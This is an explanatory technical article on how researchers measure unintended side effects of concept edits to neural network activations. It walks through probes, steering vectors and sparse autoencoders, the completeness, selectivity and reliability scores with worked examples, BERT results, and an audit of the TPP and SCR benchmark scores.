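# Measuring the side effects of concept edits in a neural network's hidden layers

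## What is a concept edit, and what counts as collateral damage?

A concept edit is a change to a neural network's internal activity, made while the network runs, so that the network treats an input as having, or lacking, a concept that people can name. A radiologist might want an X-ray classifier to proceed as though the image showed a fracture. A developer might want a chatbot to answer more briefly. In language models, this practice is usually called steering. Such edits need no retraining, but they often change more than intended. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) points out that steering a model towards concision can also make it seem less expert.

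### Activations, probes and concept directions

A neural network computes in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. The first layer receives the input (pixels, or pieces of words), and the last produces the output, such as the name of a species or a probability for each possible next word. The layers in between are the hidden layers, and the numbers a hidden layer produces for a given input are its activations. We can split the network at one hidden layer into a front part $h$, which turns the input $x$ into activations $z = h(x)$, and a back part $g$, which turns those activations into the prediction $g(z)$. A concept edit replaces $z$ with another list of numbers $z'$, so the prediction becomes $g(z')$. The edit doesn't change the network's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

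A network's activations aren't labelled with concepts such as "beard" or "plural subject", so researchers train a probe to find out whether the activations carry one. A probe is a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations. Researchers run examples with known labels through the network, record the activations and fit the classifier to them. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of a probe for parts of speech, which receives a language model's activations for each word of "The cat meows for dinner" and should return determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. If the probe does well, the information is present, but the network may not use it. One reason researchers began to edit activations was to test whether it does, by changing the concept and checking whether the output changed too.

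Many probes are linear, meaning that they compute a weighted sum of the activations, $w \cdot z + b$. The weights $w$ form an arrow in the space of possible activations that points toward higher scores, and such an arrow is called a concept direction. Work on image models often uses the term concept activation vector, which *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) defines as the direction from activations of samples without the concept to activations of samples with it. A probe's weights give one estimate of that direction. Another common estimate is the average activation of examples with the concept minus the average activation of examples without it.

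A network might store a concept in a curved arrangement that no linear direction captures, and a more flexible probe could find what a linear one misses. But as Davies and Khakzar note, a flexible enough probe can also learn the concept on its own, more or less regardless of what the network represents.

### The main kinds of edit

The simplest edit adds a concept direction $v$ to the activations:

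$$z' = z + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the edit strength, and a negative value weakens the concept instead of strengthening it. Ong and colleagues apply the addition at every word-piece of the prompt and the answer, and rescale it so that a given $\alpha$ is a comparable push in different layers.

Projection removes the part of the activations that lies along a direction $v$ and keeps the rest. With $v$ scaled to length one, the edit is $z' = z - (v \cdot z)\,v$. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) notes that this edit can erase a direction but cannot strengthen or partly weaken it. A single projection may also leave traces of the concept behind. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tests INLP, which trains a probe, projects out its direction, trains a new probe on what remains,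 and repeats. The paper also tests AlterRep, which builds on INLP and moves the activations across the probe's boundary, so that "singular" becomes "plural" rather than being erased.

A third kind of edit works through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), slightly adapted, the reconstruction is

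$$\hat{z} = b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of the $i$-th entry, or latent, and $a_i \ge 0$ tells how active that latent is. Most of the $a_i$ are zero on any given word. Nobody chooses the latents in advance. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a latent and work out afterwards what it stands for, as in the much-discussed case of one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

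There are several ways to change a latent. *SAEScientist-Bench* adds $\alpha d_i$ to the activations, which is the first kind of edit with a direction from the dictionary. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) encodes the activations, raises the chosen $a_i$, decodes, and then adds back the SAE's error, the part of the original that the reconstruction missed. Without that last step, the edit would also replace the original activations with an imperfect copy, a side effect unrelated to the concept. A latent can also be clamped to a fixed value, and clamping it to zero turns it off. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) avoids clamping because one fixed value may lower the latent in contexts where it was high and raise it where it was low.

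The remaining kind of edit searches for new activations instead of using a fixed direction. The user chooses the concept values that the network should hold, and an optimiser looks for activations close to the originals from which a probe predicts those values. In the versions that Canby and colleagues test, the optimiser follows the probe's gradient and cannot change any single activation by more than a set amount.

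### The probe-based recipe and intervenability

For image classifiers, the search-based approach goes back to *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024). A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone, so a user can correct a concept and see how the label changes. Building one normally requires concept labels for the whole training set. Laguna and colleagues wanted to allow the same corrections in an ordinary, already trained network, using concept labels for only a small validation set.

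Their recipe has three steps:

1. Train a probe $q$ on the validation set to predict all the concepts from the activations $z$.
2. Given the concept values $c'$ that the user wants, find the edited activations by solving
$$\min_{z'} \; \lambda\, \mathcal{L}^{c}\big(q(z'), c'\big) + d(z, z')$$
3. Feed $z'$ to the rest of the network and read off the new prediction $g(z')$.

The first term in step 2 is the probe loss, which is large when the probe's output differs from $c'$. The second is the distance from the original activations, measured as straight-line distance in most of their experiments. $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms and so acts as the edit strength. In one of their examples, the classifier mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter. The user corrects a handful of concepts by hand, the optimiser adjusts the activations to match, and the label changes to "grizzly bear".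 The same procedure can also change a correct "grizzly bear" label to an incorrect "polar bear".

The probe loss penalises any drift in the concepts that the user did not edit. The list $c'$ has an entry for every concept the probe predicts. In the experiments, it starts as a copy of the probe's own predictions, and true values replace only the entries chosen for editing. This safeguard covers only the concepts on the list, and it depends on how accurately the probe predicts them.

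To score their edits, Laguna and colleagues define intervenability, the average drop in task loss that the edit brings about:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}^{y}(g(z), y) - \mathcal{L}^{y}(g(z'), y)\big]$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $\mathcal{L}^{y}$ grows as the prediction gets worse, and the average runs over inputs and over choices of $c'$. The number is positive if correct concept values lead to better predictions, which is not always the case. For example, the edits did not improve the predictions of chest X-ray classifiers until Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers for the purpose.

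But intervenability compares two losses at the network's output, and a shift in some other concept may not affect either. Suppose that correcting "fierce" also lowers the reading for "muscle". If the label barely depends on "muscle", the loss falls about as much as it would if only "fierce" had changed. If the unwanted shift happens to favour the right label, the loss falls further and the edit scores better because of its side effect. Only a shift away from the right label worsens the score, and even then the score combines that harm with the benefit of the correction.

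In the experiments on synthetic data, raising $\lambda$ made the edits more effective at improving predictions, but it also moved the activations further from the originals. In plots of their two main axes of variation, the edited activations mostly stay among the originals at $\lambda = 0.2$, while many lie outside that region at $\lambda = 0.4$. The default in the main experiments is 0.8. A better task score can therefore go along with activations unlike those the network normally produces. The plots don't prove that other concepts moved, because they show only where the activations lie, not what they mean.

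### Why an edit spills over

Moving a hidden state along one concept's direction can also move it along another's, just as walking north-east takes you both north and east. For two directions $u$ and $v$ of length one, adding $\alpha u$ changes the reading along $v$ by $\alpha\,(u \cdot v)$. If the directions for "necktie" and "mustache" have an overlap of 0.5, a push of 4 units towards "necktie" raises "mustache" by 2. Projection, which deletes everything along $u$, also removes some of what the network stored along $v$. Neither edit changes the reading along $v$ if the two directions are at right angles.

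Part of the overlap comes from the data used to fit the directions. Erogullari and colleagues fitted directions for 40 attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties often appear together because both appear on men. Concepts that appeared together in the photographs got similar directions, and using such a direction to insert a necktie into an image could also add a mustache. The researchers then refitted the directions with a penalty on overlap. The new directions were almost at right angles to each other and distinguished images with and without each concept nearly as well as the originals, so at least some of the overlap came from the fitting rather than the network.

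Refitting will not always be enough. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and networks seem to represent more features than that, which is called superposition. Some feature directions must then overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reading along one of these directions also picks up the others that are active on the same input. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) adds that some features share dimensions because they are related in the data, rather than because dimensions are scarce.

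The angle between two directions does not determine how far an edit spills over. In the three language models that Ong and colleagues tested, similarity between steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in how behaviours affected one another. One reason is that overlap is the same in both orders, whereas steering behaviour A can raise B while steering B lowers A. Later layers also transform the edited activations, so small overlaps can grow or vanish.

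### Side effects, damage and correct consequences

A side effect is any change outside the edit's target, good or bad. Collateral damage is a side effect that is unintended and harmful. The literature does not always distinguish the two. Ong and colleagues use "side effect" broadly, for any effect on a behaviour other than the steered one. Nguyen and colleagues define "collateral damage" as the expected squared change along non-target feature directions. This quantity grows with any change along those directions, even one a user would welcome, so by the definitions above it measures side effects.

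The distinction matters because a correct edit should have some side effects. Research on knowledge editing, which rewrites facts in a language model (usually by changing its weights), has dealt with this problem for years. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) points out that if an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the country of the Colosseum should change too. A single count of other facts that changed would therefore mix correct changes with errors. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) separately list the facts that should change with each edit and those that should stay the same. Across five existing methods on the language model GPT-J, an average of 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, while 64.7% of those that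 should have stayed the same changed.

Image classifiers raise the same issue. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) consider it a defect when a user corrects "white wing" and the model's estimate for "white belly" does not change, since the two tend to go together in birds. They train an extra module to update the related concepts, which in some cases cuts the number of corrections needed to reach a given accuracy by more than 70%. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) builds a similar dependence between concepts into the model itself. By contrast, the method of Laguna and colleagues penalises any change in the concepts that the user left alone.

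Both views are reasonable because they suit different uses. When a user corrects a model's misreading of a wing, the correction is also evidence about the belly, so the model's estimate of the belly may rightly change too. A user testing whether a classifier relies on neckties needs to remove the necktie without changing the beard. The same shift in a related concept can therefore be a correct consequence in the first case and damage in the second, and measuring the activations can't distinguish the two. Evaluators have to specify in advance which changes count as damage, because if they decide afterwards, they can excuse almost any side effect as a correct consequence. Even then, a perfect score may be impossible. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods that try to separate the attributes a language model stores, warns that two attributes might not be fully separable in the model.

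### Where evaluators look for damage

Probe readings of other concepts are the measurements closest to the edit. Canby and colleagues take them before and after the edit, using validation probes trained separately from the probes that make the edit. These readings can reveal a shift that never reaches the output, but only in concepts for which someone has trained a probe.

Evaluators also examine the network's outputs on inputs where the edit should have no effect. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steer chatbots to stop refusing harmless questions, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, and check that the chatbots still refuse harmful ones. A finer-grained measure is output divergence, the distance between the edited and unedited models' output probabilities on the same input.

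Held-out task accuracy is the share of labelled examples, none of them used in making the edit, that the edited network gets right. An image classifier is usually tested on the task it was built for. For language models, Goyal and Daumé use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. Accuracy is the measure most directly related to what users care about, but it gives little information about which concept changed.

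An edit can also make a language model's writing repetitive or incoherent. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, some edits made with a competing type of SAE leave the model repeating the same tokens. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average coherence score of 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the same traits. A common automatic measure of fluency is perplexity, the exponential of a language model's average loss per token on a text. It is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the text's tokens.

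Papers use different names for what these checks measure. Goyal and Daumé distinguish efficacy (whether the edit changes its target) from specificity (whether it changes only its target), and list locality and selectivity as other names for specificity. Canby and colleagues use the terms completeness and selectivity, as does *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026). *RAVEL* has a "Cause" score and an isolation score. The ideas are nearly the same, but the measurements can differ a good deal, since one paper may base selectivity on probe readings and another may base specificity on refusals. Specificity also means little without efficacy, because an edit that does nothing is perfectly specific. In research on probes, "selectivity" can also mean the gap between a probe's accuracy on real properties and its accuracy on nonsense ones.

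## Did the edit move other concepts that probes can read?

The most direct way to look for a side effect is to probe the activations for other concepts before and after the edit. Suppose an edit makes an image classifier treat a bear as fierce. If a probe for "muscle" gives a probability of 0.4 before the edit and 0.8 after it, the edit has probably changed more than fierceness. But the result also depends on the probe, and a badly chosen one can hide damage or show damage that isn't there.

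### Why the probe that made the edit cannot test it

Many editing methods start from a probe and change the activations until the probe gives the desired output. Using the same probe to check the edit is then close to pointless, because there are usually many ways to change a classifier's output, and some of them exploit its quirks. Three of the methods that Canby and colleagues test come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. An edit of this kind might change the probe's output without affecting the rest of the network.

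For concepts that the edit should leave alone, the bias can be built into the method. Laguna and colleagues penalise any drift in the probe's readings of the untouched concepts, whether they pick the concepts to correct at random or by how uncertain the probe is about them. If an evaluator later uses the same probe to measure how far "muscle" moved, the measured change will be small because the optimiser kept it small, so the probe will understate the damage.

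A validation probe avoids this problem because it isn't used to make the edit. Researchers train it separately, on different examples, and use it to read the activations before and after the edit. It also has to be accurate. A probe whose output didn't depend on the activations would give the same reading before and after any edit, so every edit would seem free of side effects.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

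In a paper that first appeared in August 2024, Canby and colleagues computed three scores from validation-probe readings. Each reading is a set of probabilities, one for each value the concept can take. They compared readings using total variation distance, $\delta$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept, $\delta$ is the size of the change in the probability of "yes".

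Completeness measures how fully the edit changed its target. If the edit is meant to give concept $Z$ a new value, then

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}_Z, P^*_Z)$$

where $\hat{P}_Z$ is the validation probe's reading after the edit and $P^*_Z$ is the ideal reading, with all the probability on the new value. If the edit is meant to erase the concept, the ideal reading gives equal probability to all $k$ possible values, and the formula becomes

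$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}_Z, P^*_Z)$$

No reading can be further than $1 - 1/k$ from an even split, so the extra factor is needed for the score to range from 0 to 1.

Selectivity measures how little the edit changed a non-target concept $Z_j$:

$$s_j = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\delta(\hat{P}_{Z_j}, P_{Z_j}), \qquad m = \max\big(1 - \min P_{Z_j},\ \max P_{Z_j}\big)$$

Here $P_{Z_j}$ is the reading before the edit, $\hat{P}_{Z_j}$ is the reading after it, and $m$ is the largest shift possible from that starting point. Canby and colleagues average this score over all the non-target concepts, and average both scores over the test inputs to get overall completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$. Reliability is their harmonic mean:

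$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so perfect selectivity can't make up for a completeness near zero.

Averaging over concepts can hide serious damage. If an edit completely reverses one of 39 non-target concepts and leaves the other 38 alone, its selectivity is still 0.97. An evaluator with a long list of concepts should therefore report the score for the most damaged concept as well as the average. The list should also leave out any concept that a correct edit ought to change.

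### A worked example with two concepts

In a simple example, a hidden layer has two activations, currently $(-1, 0.75)$. The validation probe for concept A has the direction $(1, 0)$, and the probe for concept B has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts each probe's weighted sum into a probability. We want the network to treat A as present without changing B, so we add 2 to the first activation.

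The weighted sum for A rises from $-1$ to $1$, which raises its probability from 0.27 to 0.73. The ideal is 1, so completeness is 0.73. The sum for B rises from $0$ to $1.2$, which raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.77. The largest possible shift from 0.50 is 0.50, and the edit caused a shift of 0.27, so selectivity is $1 - 0.27/0.50 = 0.46$. Reliability is 0.57.

Here is how that edit compares with some alternatives:

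| Change to the activations | A after | B after | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| $(+2, 0)$ | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| $(+4, 0)$ | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| $(+2, -1.5)$ | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The unedited model has a reliability of 0.42, because the probe for A already assigned some probability to "present" before any edit. So the 0.57 is less impressive than it looks, and an evaluator should always calculate the unedited model's score too. Doubling the edit improves completeness but reduces selectivity so much that reliability falls below that of the unedited model. The last edit, which also lowers the second activation by just enough to cancel the effect on B, scores highest.

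But if these two probes had been used to design that last edit, as in the method of Laguna and colleagues, its perfect selectivity on them would be guaranteed in advance. A validation probe for B, trained on other examples, might have a slightly different direction, say $(0.8, 0.6)$. On that probe, B rises from 0.41 to 0.59, and selectivity is 0.70 rather than 1.00.

Selectivity also depends on a concept's starting value, so two edits that shift the concept equally far can get different scores. A rise of 0.27 in B lowers selectivity by 0.54 if B starts at 0.50, but by only 0.30 if B starts at 0.10, where it has more room to rise.

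### What happened in BERT

Canby and colleagues tried their scores on subject-verb agreement in BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words. Given "the boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock", because "boy" is singular. The edits targeted the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural). The non-target concept was the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys"), which doesn't affect the correct verb form.

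The sentences came from a collection of more than a million from Wikipedia. Canby and colleagues used 40% to train the validation probes, another 40% to train the probes that made the edits, and the remaining 20% for testing. In the validation probes' share, they dropped sentences until the subject's number was statistically independent of the other noun's, because otherwise a probe for the subject might have learned to rely partly on the other noun. They left the correlation in the editing probes' data, since people who edit models in practice often can't remove it.

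The validation probe for the subject was right 99.4% of the time. The probe for the other noun was right 88.4% of the time, but always predicting "singular" would have been right about 81.5% of the time. Only about a sixth of the test sentences had such a noun. The selectivity scores therefore depend on one concept and a probe of middling accuracy.

The experiment covered six methods. FGSM takes a single step along the editing probe's gradient, PGD takes many small ones, and AutoAttack combines several attacks. AlterRep and INLP share the same set of linear probes, the first to switch the concept and the second to erase it. RLACE also erases, by deleting directions chosen so that no linear probe can recover the concept. These are the final-layer scores, with each method at the edit strength that gave it the highest reliability:

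| Method | Intended change | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | switch the number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | switch the number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | switch the number | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | switch the number | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | erase the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erase the number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

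No method did well on both completeness and selectivity. The gradient-based methods changed the subject's number fairly thoroughly but greatly disturbed the other noun. The erasing methods disturbed the other noun least but left most of the target in place. For a concept with two values, INLP's completeness of 0.33 means the validation probe still gave one value a probability of about 0.83 on average, when the goal was an even split. Beyond a certain strength, stronger edits lowered selectivity, and reliability levelled off or fell.

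In layers 1 to 9 of BERT's 12, all three gradient-based methods were more reliable than AlterRep, which led only in layers 10 to 12. PGD and FGSM achieved the highest reliability of any layer in layer 4. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may store grammatical number in a more nonlinear form in its early and middle layers. The gradient-based methods use nonlinear probes, so they could capture such a form where a linear method could not. In the last layers, a linear edit is enough, and the extra flexibility mostly does damage. An evaluator who tests only one layer could therefore recommend the wrong method for another.

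The scores also depend on the validation probe. Canby and colleagues used small neural networks for their main results. When they switched to linear probes, the ranking of the methods at each layer stayed the same, but AlterRep, INLP and RLACE all lost selectivity, and INLP and RLACE gained completeness. A linear probe can only use information encoded along straight directions, which is the kind a linear edit changes, so it detects more of the edit's effect. Selectivity scores from papers that use different probes are therefore hard to compare, even if the formula is the same.

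Testing a single point of grammar in BERT is narrow, and BERT was already old in 2024. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, from May 2026, applies the same three scores to agreement and several other grammatical tasks in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with about 8 billion parameters, and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Its editing method, HDMI, reaches perfect completeness and mostly beats AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on reliability. FGSM is more selective on one set of sentences, about reflexive pronouns such as "themselves". The concepts are still grammatical ones with clear labels. Concepts like politeness or expertise would be harder to test, because people disagree about which texts have them.

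### Two scores for sparse autoencoders

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, November 2024) introduced Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which the same group later included in *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests. TPP is meant to grade an SAE by how cleanly its latents separate concepts. It does this by editing one concept and using probes to check others, so it is also a way to look for side effects.

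It starts with texts that fall into several classes, such as short biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, and a probe for each class. For each class, the evaluator picks the $N$ latents that contribute most to that class's probe. In the 2024 version, a latent's contribution is

$$(d \cdot w)\,(\bar{a}_{\text{in}} - \bar{a}_{\text{out}})$$

where $d$ is the latent's direction, $w$ is the probe's weights, and $\bar{a}_{\text{in}}$ and $\bar{a}_{\text{out}}$ are the latent's average activity on texts inside and outside the class. A latent scores highly if it points the same way as the probe and is more active on the right texts. The evaluator then sets the chosen latents to zero and measures all the probes again.

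Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the removal of the latents for class $i$. TPP is the average drop in the targeted class's probe minus the average drop in the others:

$$\text{TPP} = \operatorname{mean}_{i=j}(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i\neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

(Both papers print the subtractions the other way round, which would make good scores negative. The version here matches their descriptions.)

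If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 5 points on average, that class contributes 0.20 to TPP. A drop of 45 points for dentists and 25 for the other classes also gives 0.20, although the side effects are five times as large. TPP alone therefore doesn't show how large the side effects were, and evaluators who care about them need to see the two averages separately. TPP also has no validation probe in the sense used above. The same probe is used to pick the latents and to measure the drop on the target, which favours a large drop.

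Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) comes from the same two papers. It begins with a classifier trained on deliberately lopsided data, for instance biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier learns to use gender as well as profession. The evaluator removes the latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on balanced data:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

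$A_{\text{base}}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the removal, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If these are 60%, 78% and 90%, the removal has closed 18 of the 30 points between $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{oracle}}$, so SCR is 0.6. A removal that also erases information about profession can't raise accuracy by much, so this side effect lowers SCR.

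### An audit of TPP and SCR

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (May 2026) checked whether such scores can be trusted and concluded that researchers should stop using both TPP and SCR. Chanin also co-wrote *SAEBench*.

Chanin checked how repeatable the scores were by measuring the same SAE, from the Gemma Scope collection, five times with different random seeds. With 50 latents removed, TPP averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021, a variation of 23%. Two SAEs measured once each would therefore have to differ by 0.083, nearly the whole score, for the gap to be meaningful. Three other SAEs varied less at that setting, by 18%, 7.3% and 5.7%. For the first SAE, the variation was 39% with 10 latents removed and only 2.8% with 500. SCR was steadier, varying by 4.4% with 10 latents removed.

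Chanin also checked how the scores changed during training, measuring four SAEs at 28 points as they trained on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B. One would expect a useful score to rise with training. TPP fell for all four SAEs after the first 100 million tokens when 50 or more latents were removed, but rose for all four when 10 or fewer were removed. SCR fell for two of the four even with 10 latents removed.

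This seems to contradict the 2024 paper, in which Karvonen and colleagues removed up to 50 latents and reported that TPP rose during training, but the two results could both be right if TPP climbs steeply at first and then slips. The 2024 measurements began with an untrained SAE and ran to about 200 million tokens, and some types of SAE reached 80% of their final score in the first tenth of that. Chanin's trends leave out the first 100 million tokens and continue to 1.5 billion. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also used different layers of the model and partly different kinds of SAE.

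The score may fall because SAEs really do get worse at separating concepts as they train, even while they get better at reconstructing activations. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR got worse for most types of SAE as the dictionary grew, and they suggested that a larger dictionary splits one concept among many latents. Something similar could happen over a long training run. To tell whether the falling score is right, one needs to know how good each SAE actually is.

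For that, Chanin used synthetic activations, which were random mixtures of 16,384 known feature directions. This let Chanin compare the dictionaries of 35 trained SAEs, of five types, with the true directions. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and two measures of true quality, which are how closely the latents' directions match the real ones and how accurately the latents switch on when the real features are present. A good score should have a clearly positive correlation with at least one of these measures.

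| Score | Latents removed | Correlation with matching directions | Correlation with correct activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 100 | +0.46 | −0.57 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

SCR looks reasonable with 10 latents removed but becomes misleading with 100 or more. Even at 10, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP isn't reliable at any number of latents removed. It is noisy and unrelated to how well the directions match when few are removed. Removing many makes it steadier and better at tracking the directions, but the score then falls during training. TPP also correlated more strongly with how well the directions match when Chanin computed it for features that the SAEs were too small to have learned, although a sound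 score should show no correlation for those features.

Some evidence does favor TPP and SCR. On three variants of the synthetic data, TPP with 10 latents removed had correlations of 0.65 to 0.77 with matching directions. But each variant had only nine SAEs, including the perfect one and three that Chanin had deliberately spoiled, which made them easier to tell apart. When Chanin shuffled the directions of a real SAE's latents, SCR dropped from 0.21 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, while the scores on three other popular tests hardly changed. So TPP and SCR can probably distinguish a broken SAE from a working one, but they can't support finer comparisons between decent SAEs.

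*SAEBench* reports the odd result that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised language model got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the finished model. It warns against reading this as a fault in TPP, because probes on the random model start from much lower accuracy, so the drops in accuracy aren't comparable. That is a fair reply, but it also means that TPP scores from different models shouldn't be compared.

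Chanin's audit is about ranking SAEs and doesn't test the validation-probe scores of Canby and colleagues, but its methods would be easy to apply to them. The standard errors for the BERT results are tiny (below 0.002), but they reflect variation between test sentences, and retraining the probes with new seeds could change the scores by more than that.

### Probes that rely on a correlated concept

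A probe for one concept may partly read another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that actually detects how common a word is. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe can give weight to something other than its intended concept even if the network stores that concept in its own separate activations and those activations predict it perfectly.

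This happens because training tends to favour a wide margin, a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Suppose one activation stores profession and another stores gender, and we train a gender probe on four people. Writing the profession activation first, the two women are at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$, and the two men are at $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -3)$. A probe that uses only the gender activation classifies everyone correctly, and the nearest person is 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that weights both activations equally also classifies everyone correctly, but the nearest person is 1.41 units away. Training for the widest margin therefore produces the second probe, although profession adds nothing to its accuracy.

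Projecting out that probe's direction moves the people at $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -3)$, who have the same profession, to $(0, 0)$ and $(2, -2)$. Their profession readings now differ because of their gender, so a classifier that used only profession before the edit would start to depend on gender. Kumar and colleagues also show that repeating the projection, as INLP does, can eventually destroy all the information in the activations. In their experiments on four datasets, the projections removed more of the useful features as the correlation between task and concept grew, until the classifier did no better than chance.

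A validation probe can have the same fault, and its readings then show damage that never happened. In the worked example above, the probe for B had the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the network stores B only in the second activation, adding 2 to the first activation didn't change B, and the selectivity of 0.46 reflects an error in the probe. We can't distinguish this case from real damage using the probe's readings.

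Canby and colleagues address this by making the labels independent before training the validation probes. This helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. In the example with four people, gender and profession are already independent, since each combination occurs once. The probe still mixes them because the two people nearest the boundary happen to fit the stereotype. In a large and varied dataset, the examples near the boundary would probably include every combination, so the problem should shrink.

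With many concepts, balancing soon becomes impossible. Two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations, while the 13 findings that Laguna and colleagues use for chest X-rays have 8,192. The problem is worse in their animal photographs, because every image of a species has the same 85 labels, so the 50 species provide at most 50 combinations. A probe could learn to recognise a grizzly bear and predict "fierce" and "muscle" from the species. If an edit then made the activations look more like those of a grizzly bear, the probe readings for all the bear's attributes would shift together, and nobody could tell which attributes the edit had changed.

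Canby and colleagues also reply that Kumar and colleagues' evidence concerns edits that erase a concept and doesn't carry over to edits that switch it to another value. The BERT results support this only in part. AlterRep used the same probes as INLP and was far more reliable, but this was because of its higher completeness. INLP did slightly better on selectivity, the measure where collateral damage would show.

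### Activations that no input would produce

Validation probes are trained on ordinary activations, but an edit can produce very different ones. In Laguna and colleagues' synthetic experiments, strong edits moved many activations outside the region that the originals occupy. A probe still returns a number there, but nobody has checked its accuracy on such activations. A linear probe keeps applying the same linear rule, while a nonlinear one may return almost any value.

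Canby and colleagues think INLP and RLACE score poorly on completeness because erasing a concept produces activations unlike any the probes have seen. If an edit switches "boy" from singular to plural, the new activations should resemble those from the same sentence with "boys". An edit that erases number has no real sentence to match, because every English noun in that position is singular or plural. The probes' readings may therefore be a poor measure of how well the erasure worked.

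The scoring rule may add to the problem. About 70% of the subjects in the test sentences were singular. If the activations contain no information about number, a probe might well output that base rate. The completeness formula gives a full score only for an even split, so it would score this perfect erasure at 0.60. Canby and colleagues reply that there is no reason to expect the base rate from a probe that never trained on erased activations, but the same argument applies to an even split. Their low scores for erasing edits are therefore weaker evidence than their high scores for AlterRep, which the network's output also supports.

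### Readings that change while the output stays the same

An edit could change a probe's reading a good deal without affecting what the model does, because later layers may never use what the probe reads. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a clear case in BAGEL, a model that handles both images and text. A probe with access to all the activations read the concept with an accuracy of at least 0.999, and even a probe limited to a single direction did better than chance. Yet edits along that direction, or along several directions at once, had no selective effect on the output. In Chameleon-7B, an edit along one direction did have a selective effect.

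Probes also differ in how much their directions affect the network's output. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compares several probes trained to detect whether a statement is true, and counts how often an edit along each probe's direction changes the output as intended. The direction based on the difference between average activations had the weakest effect. So two validation probes for the same non-target concept could be similarly accurate, but a shift in activations might affect the output only along one probe's direction.

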